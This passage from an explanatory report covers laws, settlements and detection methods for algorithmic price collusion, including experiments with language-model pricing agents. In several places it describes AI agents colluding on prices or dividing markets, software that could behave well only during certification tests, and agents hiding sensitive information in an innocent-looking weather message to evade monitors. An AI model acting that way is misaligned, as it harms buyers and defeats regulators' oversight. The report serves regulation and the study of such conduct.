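States have recovered much less. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million in a deal approved by a judge in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports a further $9.3 million for the District of Columbia. These payments and the renters' fund total about $383 million. Other deals, including one between Greystar and Kentucky,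 would add to that.

### State, city and federal measures

Settlements bind only the companies that sign them, but California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data, public or private, to recommend or influence a price or another commercial term.

Using such an algorithm isn't illegal in itself. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also forbids coercing someone to adopt the recommended price, and this may be the more important change because it doesn't require an agreement among competitors. The law doesn't define coercion, but a court might apply the term to the vendor in Harrington and Ortner's model, which permanently cuts off clients who depart from its advice. A chatbot answering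 a shopkeeper's question would almost certainly not count as coercion.

AB 325 also makes it easier to bring any case under California's main antitrust law. A complaint has to make an agreement plausible but doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law on rent-setting software took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them, and recommends rents, lease terms or occupancy. It makes no exception for public data. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such software breaks the law, even without being coerced or agreeing on anything with other landlords.

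Connecticut and several cities, including San Francisco and Philadelphia, have taken a narrower approach by banning rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data. In Congress, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would apply a similar ban to all industries and cover algorithms trained on such data. Courts would in some cases presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive information through an algorithm, and companies would have to disclose their use of pricing algorithms.

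| Measure | Covers | Restricts use of public data? | Requires proof of an agreement or coercion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | RealPage's rent software | No, but its design rules still apply | No |
| California's AB 325 | All industries | Yes | Yes, one or the other |
| New York's law | Residential rents | Yes | No |
| San Francisco's ordinance | Residential rents | No | No |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act (bill) | All industries | No | No |

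Although California's and New York's laws both cover public data, a landlord who freely follows a program that analyses neighbours' advertised rents is probably acting legally in California but may be breaking the law in New York.

In 2025 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill to ban rent-setting algorithms. He worried that it would take away a useful tool for managing vacancies and discourage the supply of rental housing.

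### Is a recommended rent free speech?

RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025 and New York in November 2025. It argues that a recommended rent is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a government can't ban advice based on lawful information.

Supreme Court precedents support both sides. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors, saying that creating and sharing information is speech. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), it upheld an order against union pickets pressing a company to join an illegal restraint of trade. The pickets' speech had no protection because it was an integral part of illegal conduct.

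*Giboney* fits California's law, which requires a conspiracy or coercion, better than it fits New York's. To defend a ban on advice from public data, a state must show that following the advice is harmful conduct even when the landlords have no agreement. The rent cuts that users of pricing software made in the 2009 recession wouldn't help its case. Limits on private data are easier to defend because a state can point to competitors' exchange of confidential information rather than to the advice.

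### Guidance from competition authorities

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) advises firms to make sure that competitors' confidential information has no influence on their prices, even if they never see it. A firm that can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on such information may be breaking the law, even if the vendor hasn't said that it does. Vendors can be liable too, for instance if they use confidential information from competing firms to advise each of them. For firms that price with language models, the CMA suggests testing how the model responds to different prompts and explicitly instructing it not to collude.

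The CMA has also updated its leniency policy, which offers cartel members a reduced penalty, or none, if they confess. The policy now expressly covers exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Fines can reach 10 percent of a firm's annual turnover, so the incentive to confess can be large. People who report a cartel can also receive up to £250,000.

Leniency may work less well here than against an ordinary cartel. It usually works because every member knows about the cartel and fears another will confess first. A hotel that knows only its own recommended rate may not realise it has anything to confess. The vendor knows much more, but it would be reporting its own customers and perhaps ending its business. A former employee of the vendor might be the best source, which makes the reward for individuals useful.

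The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a shared algorithm as one way of exchanging information indirectly. The Commission also sought more research through a 2025 call for tenders on "Modern pricing and risks of collusion", cited by Hillenbrand and colleagues.

American firms have had less guidance since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew several older documents. The agencies are now revising their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In *The Prompt* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts, including former senior officials, what the new version should cover. Several wanted the agencies to restore safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a firm can share information without expecting a challenge. Others wanted a clear position on outside pricing algorithms that use private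 data from several competitors.

One expert called for restoring a 1996 health care policy that many other industries also relied on. It generally protected surveys of prices and costs if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five firms contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. The results also had to be too general to reveal any one firm's figures.

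Those conditions made sense for a printed survey but would be less reliable for software. A model can combine many old averages with current public prices to estimate fairly well what a particular competitor is charging. RealPage's limits require data to be at least twelve months old, instead of three, and also restrict what the software does with it. A new safe harbour would probably need similar limits on use to be worth much to buyers.

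### What a ban on private data costs

A ban on private data is attractive because it is easy to state, and a vendor can comply without predicting how its advice will affect the market. But the ban also removes whatever improvement the pooled data made to the advice. Greystar could still learn a great deal from its own 820,000 apartments, whereas an owner with one new building has almost no data of its own. A complete ban could therefore favour large landlords. The Justice Department says the exception for surrogates is meant to help smaller and less established owners.

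Software vendors face the opposite effect. The department alleged that RealPage's huge store of private data kept other vendors from competing unless they collected similar data. A ban makes that store less valuable, so a newcomer could compete by forecasting better rather than by collecting similar data.

The effect of sharing data also depends on who designs the software. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) compares a common vendor that designs algorithms for competing firms with firms that each design their own. Data sharing hurts buyers in both cases, but more under the common vendor. When firms' profits are also counted, the overall effect of sharing is harmful under the common vendor but beneficial when firms design their own algorithms.

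This supports focusing on companies like RealPage, which both pooled the data and designed the software. The case for banning a shared dataset that firms analyse separately is weaker, unless the aim is only to protect buyers.

In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington (2025) argues that some recently proposed remedies don't properly account for the benefits of better pricing and may not prevent the harm. Both objections apply to data limits, which can make forecasts worse and don't restrict software that follows public prices or learns to keep prices high.

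### Rules for the vendor's design

Harrington distinguishes three ways a vendor can cause harm. It can help its clients fix prices, enable a harmful exchange of information, or raise prices without its clients' approval or even knowledge. Conspiracy law covers the first, and data limits are best suited to the second. In *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*, a working paper from December 2025, Harrington and the law professor Samuel Weinstein propose a remedy for the third, which the vendor causes alone.

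The other rules don't easily cover that harm. AB 325's conspiracy offence doesn't apply because the clients have no agreement with each other, and a rule against coercion doesn't apply to a vendor that relies on persuasion. A data ban doesn't prevent the harm if the vendor can forecast demand well from each client's own records and public prices.

One possible rule would require a vendor to design each client's software for that client's profit alone, instead of treating its clients as a group. In the example based on Harrington and Ortner's model, buyers would recover the 0.39 they lose when firms share a vendor, and clients would still get prices that follow demand. Buyers would gain more if the vendor were running a cartel, because the rule would bring the average price from as much as 4.94 back to 4.

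Vendors could reasonably object that such a rule is vague. Real software doesn't pursue profit in a single step, and some landlords have innocent reasons to limit rent cuts. The settlement's design rules are narrower but easier to follow, because RealPage can tell whether its limits on increases and cuts are equal without working out who profits from them.

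## Detecting and preventing coordinated advice

A rule that a vendor must design each client's software for that client alone is useful only if someone can check whether the vendor follows it. Researchers have proposed checks that use either market prices or a single firm's records. They have also tried to prevent coordination by changing the data that pricing software receives, the instructions it is given, or the penalties applied to it.

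### Prices and the number of adopters

Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, sets out the test based on his two kinds of vendor. If the firms have an agreement, adopters' average price should rise as more firms adopt, because fewer outsiders remain to undercut them. The average should not change with the number of adopters if the firms adopted independently.

The table applies his formulas to the running example, which has six firms and a competitive price of 4. His model assumes many small firms, so the figures are only illustrative.

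| Firms using the adviser | Adopters' average price if they coordinate | Other firms' price if adopters coordinate | Everyone's average price if adopters act independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 4.77 | 4.14 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 5.50 | – | 4.00 |

An investigator needs to know which firms adopted the software and when, what they charged, and what else affected their prices. The number of adopters also has to vary over time or between markets. A competition authority can demand most of this information from the vendor and its clients. An outsider may have to infer adoption from changes in pricing, as Assad and colleagues did for German petrol stations. They found that adopters charge more when more of their rivals adopt, which Harrington treats as a proof of concept.

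The order in which firms adopt can distort the test's result. Suppose the six firms act independently, but those with the lowest costs adopt first. If unit costs are 0.4 for the first two, 1 for the next two and 1.6 for the last two, the three pairs charge 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3 respectively. The adopters' average price then rises from 3.70 to 3.85 to 4.00 as each pair joins, although no firm has changed its price. If high-cost firms adopt first, the average is pulled down instead, which can hide a real agreement. Tracking the prices of the same early adopters as others join would solve this problem, but the test could still be distorted if software spreads fastest where demand is growing.

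Even a real rise in adopters' prices might not prove an agreement. A vendor that takes a percentage of its clients' sales could raise prices as its share of the market grows, without telling its clients. Harrington therefore offers the test as a plus factor, to use alongside other evidence, and as a way to choose which cases to investigate. A vendor that knew about the test could design its software to pass, but it would have to give up some of the profit that makes a cartel willing to pay for the software.

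### What a firm could have earned

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only one firm's records. The auditor takes every period in which the firm charged a particular price, p, and finds the one replacement, q, that would have earned the most across those periods. In each period the replacement gains

(q − c)·x(q) − (p − c)·x(p),

where c is the unit cost and x is the number of units the firm would have sold at each price, given what its rivals charged. The firm's regret is its average gain per period from making the best replacement for every price it used.

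A firm's regret is the profit it gives up by not undercutting its rival. In the two-firm example, a firm that charges 5.5 alongside its rival has a regret of 2.53, because it could have earned that much more by charging 4.375. At the competitive price, its regret is zero. An auditor can measure regret without evidence of messages or punishment. That would help with language models like those in Lee's experiment, which kept prices high but rarely punished price cuts.

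A simpler audit would compare the firm's profit with what it could have earned from one fixed price, but a firm with private information can evade it. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can tell which buyers won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same collusive price as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it would pass this audit, even though it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66.

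The firm's records don't show what it would have sold at other prices, so its software has to try some of them at random and record the probability of each. If the software had a 1 in 20 chance of choosing a price, the auditor multiplies the sales at that price by 20, which gives the right answer on average. The first version of the audit required software to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the firm would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did try, which is the worst case for the firm.

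The audit can require a lot of data. Suppose a firm chooses among ten prices and gives at least a 10 percent chance to any price it is considering. If the auditor tolerates regret of up to 5 percent of the highest price, the refined paper's formula guarantees 95 percent reliability after about 80 million pricing decisions. The formula covers the worst case, so far fewer decisions might be enough in practice, but the audit still suits a large online seller better than a hotel.

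The auditor also needs to estimate the firm's costs accurately, because a collusive price can look competitive to an auditor who overestimates them. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller's regret was about 0.012, twice the limit in the example. The seller would have passed, with regret of about 0.003, if the auditor had accepted that its cost might be 0.3.

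### Passing the audit with high prices

Even an auditor who knows the costs can pass a firm whose price is above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) considers a market in which one firm uses an algorithm that meets the audit's standard. A second firm then has a strong incentive to choose a pricing strategy that leads to high prices, which benefit both firms. The second firm's strategy can be fixed, so it can't involve a threat to punish price cuts.

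In the two-firm example, suppose the first firm's software always learns the most profitable response to the second firm's price P, which is 3 + P/4. If the second firm charges 4.21 and never changes its price, the first settles at 4.05. The first firm earns 18.65 and the second 18.08, compared with 18 each under competition. The first firm has no regret, so it passes.

The price increase here is small. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a rival can't manipulate this kind of software to earn more than it could by committing to a strategy in advance. In this example, that limit is 18.08. Auditing both firms would also help. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites the result that the market becomes fully competitive if every firm uses software that meets the standard.

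However, the second firm's regret is only 0.08, and any real audit has to tolerate some error, so it could miss this firm. It can also miss ordinary collusion for the same reason. If both firms charge 4.5, each has regret of 0.28, about 1.5 percent of its profit, while buyers lose 5.75 per period. The audit is therefore much better at catching a full cartel than a mild one.

Failing the test isn't proof of collusion either, since bad software also misses chances to profit. Hartline and colleagues think regulators could still require firms to pass, because good algorithms that meet the standard already exist.

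### Certifying agents before use

An authority could instead approve pricing agents before firms use them. Hartline and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Sellers could submit a formal proof that their software meets a published specification, or submit the software to the authority for a standard set of pass-or-fail tests. Firms could not use software that failed.

Proving that software won't collude is most realistic for simple programs, because a large neural network's behavior is hard to predict from its code. Testing is easier, but tests can't cover every situation the software will face in a real market. A developer could also design software to behave well only during the tests, as Volkswagen did with the emissions controls in its diesel cars.

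A certificate for a language model would also have to cover its prompt and data, because the same model has produced both high and low prices depending on them. Every update to the model could require a new test. Inspectors couldn't replace testing with reading the model's explanations, because *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), a study of nine models, found that a pricing model's written reasoning was not a sufficient check on its own.

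The economists Chassang and Ortner suggest attaching a second program, which Hartline and colleagues call a "pricing wrapper", to the pricing software. It would adjust the software's prices so that the two programs together meet a regret standard. This avoids having to predict how the original software will behave, but it has the same weaknesses as the regret standard.

### Adding noise to pooled data

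The legal limits on data mostly keep competitors' private records out of the software. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a milder measure, adding random errors to the records before the software receives them. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing accurate statistics without exposing any individual's data.

In Zhang's model, each firm asks a shared algorithm to estimate its rival's demand and then sets a price. Colluding firms adjust their prices step by step towards a common level, and the firm that wants the highest price pulls the others up. Noise slows or disrupts this process, but too much noise harms honest firms and their customers. Zhang derives a range of noise levels that do more good than harm.

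Honest firms could probably tolerate quite large errors about a rival's demand. In the two-firm example, the strength of each firm's demand is 10. If one firm believes its rival's is 13, it charges 4.2 instead of 4 under Zhang's pricing formula, and its profit falls from 18 to 17.92.

But a cartel doesn't need precise data either, because it can profit from a roughly right price. The software could also average out the errors over time. If demand is stable and the errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has about a tenth of the error of a single reading. And in some of Sugaya and Wolitzky's models, a cartel is more stable when its members know less about demand, so noise could help it. Zhang describes the proposal as a heuristic, and nobody seems to have tested it in a real market.

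### Instructions and penalties

Telling an agent not to collude is much easier, but the results are inconsistent. Garra tested several measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-firm market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47. The table shows results for the version of the prompt that emphasises profit.

| Measure | Average price | Share of the way to monopoly | Runs above the competitive price |
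|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |

Under the damages measure, each firm builds up a debt for its overcharges when prices are above the competitive level. Each period, the simulation deducts that debt multiplied by a probability of detection, which rises with the market price. The agents never learn the formula and see only that high prices have become less profitable. The study used one model and seven runs per measure, so the exact figures mean little, but the ranking is plausible. A real regulator would find it hard to copy the damages measure because it would need to know the competitive price.

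*Institutional AI* compares a written prohibition with public rules that carry penalties, in the two-product market where language models tend to specialise. Under the public rules, a program checks each round for signs of market division, such as a firm making mostly one product. A firm that shows these signs first gets a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. It can return to good standing by changing its behaviour.

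| | No rules | Written prohibition | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity of division (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe division | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition expressly banned dividing markets but made no reliable difference. With GPT-5 Mini, average severity rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues had found that a similar instruction pushed the same model's prices almost down to cost, so an instruction that works against high prices may not work against market division.

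The penalties deter collusion if the expected fine is larger than the gain from colluding. In the two-product example, each firm earns 1,800 per round by specialising and 1,444 by competing. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is enough if the firm expects to pay it at least 56 percent of the time, and a fine of 100 percent is enough if it expects to pay 20 percent of the time. The program fined firms 427 times in 90 runs, so being able to read the rules was evidently not enough to make the agents comply.

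The improvement may overstate the benefit to buyers. The experiment measured market division using the same signs that the program penalised, so firms could improve their scores without competing much harder on price. The lower profits partly reflect the fines, so they don't show whether firms competed much harder. The rules could also punish firms that specialise for good reasons, such as very different costs.

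The penalties reduced average severity for every combination of models. Mixing models was not enough on its own, since without any rules the average was about 3.2 for mixed pairs and 3.0 for pairs of the same model.

### How authorities screen markets and tenders

Authorities can look for suspicious patterns before anyone complains. The CMA says it is using machine learning and AI agents to screen for algorithmic collusion, and has built the expertise to examine firms' pricing systems. It is also using new data analysis and AI techniques to find bid rigging in public procurement.

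Public tenders are well suited to screening because the buyer has a record of every bid. Software could search thousands of tenders for regular gaps between offers, like those in the Latvian school-food case. Hartline and colleagues cite a more general test by Chassang and colleagues, which uses all the firms' bidding history to check whether the bids could be competitive under any reasonable beliefs about rivals. Shops and landlords are harder to screen because discounts are often private and an authority may not know which firms share an adviser.

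Even an accurate screen produces many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tenders are rigged, and a screen flags 90 percent of those but also 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 rigged tenders and 495 honest ones. The CMA therefore uses its tools to supplement legal and economic analysis.

Searching agents' messages for signs of a deal can fail because agents can disguise what they share. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information directly, learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather.

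### Comparing the methods

| Method | Who can run it | Access needed | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption test | Authorities, or plaintiffs who can demand documents | Client list, adoption dates and prices | A vendor that prices for its clients as a group |
| Regret audit | Authorities, vendors or the firm itself | The firm's prices, sales, price probabilities and likely costs | Failure to undercut rivals, with or without a shared adviser |
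| Certification | Authorities | The software, its prompt and its data | Agents that tend to price high |
| Noise | Vendors, probably under an order | The pooled data | Coordination through rivals' private data |
| Instructions | Firms and vendors | The agent's prompt | Collusion that nobody intended |
| Rules with penalties | Authorities, or perhaps marketplaces | Market results and the power to fine | Repeated coordination, including market division |
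| Screening | Authorities | Market or tender records | Patterns that deserve an investigation |

The two statistical tests can give different results for the same software. In Harrington's model, a vendor that sells to independent firms keeps the average price at 4 however many of them subscribe, so it passes the adoption test. But the vendor advises clients to charge 5 in strong segments and 3 in weak ones. If every firm subscribes and follows this advice, a client could earn 0.125 more per segment by charging 4.75 and 3.25 instead, and a sensitive regret audit would detect this.

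Neither test detects market division well. A shop with a town to itself charges its most profitable price, so its prices show no regret, and it has no sales records from towns it stays out of. An investigator would learn more by asking the adviser which areas it told each client to avoid.

Firms whose software makes the same mistakes can also pass the regret audit. In the earlier example, two firms used the same model to decide who got a discount. Neither firm could have gained by switching either group of customers the model identified to the other price. A better model would help those customers more than a fine would.
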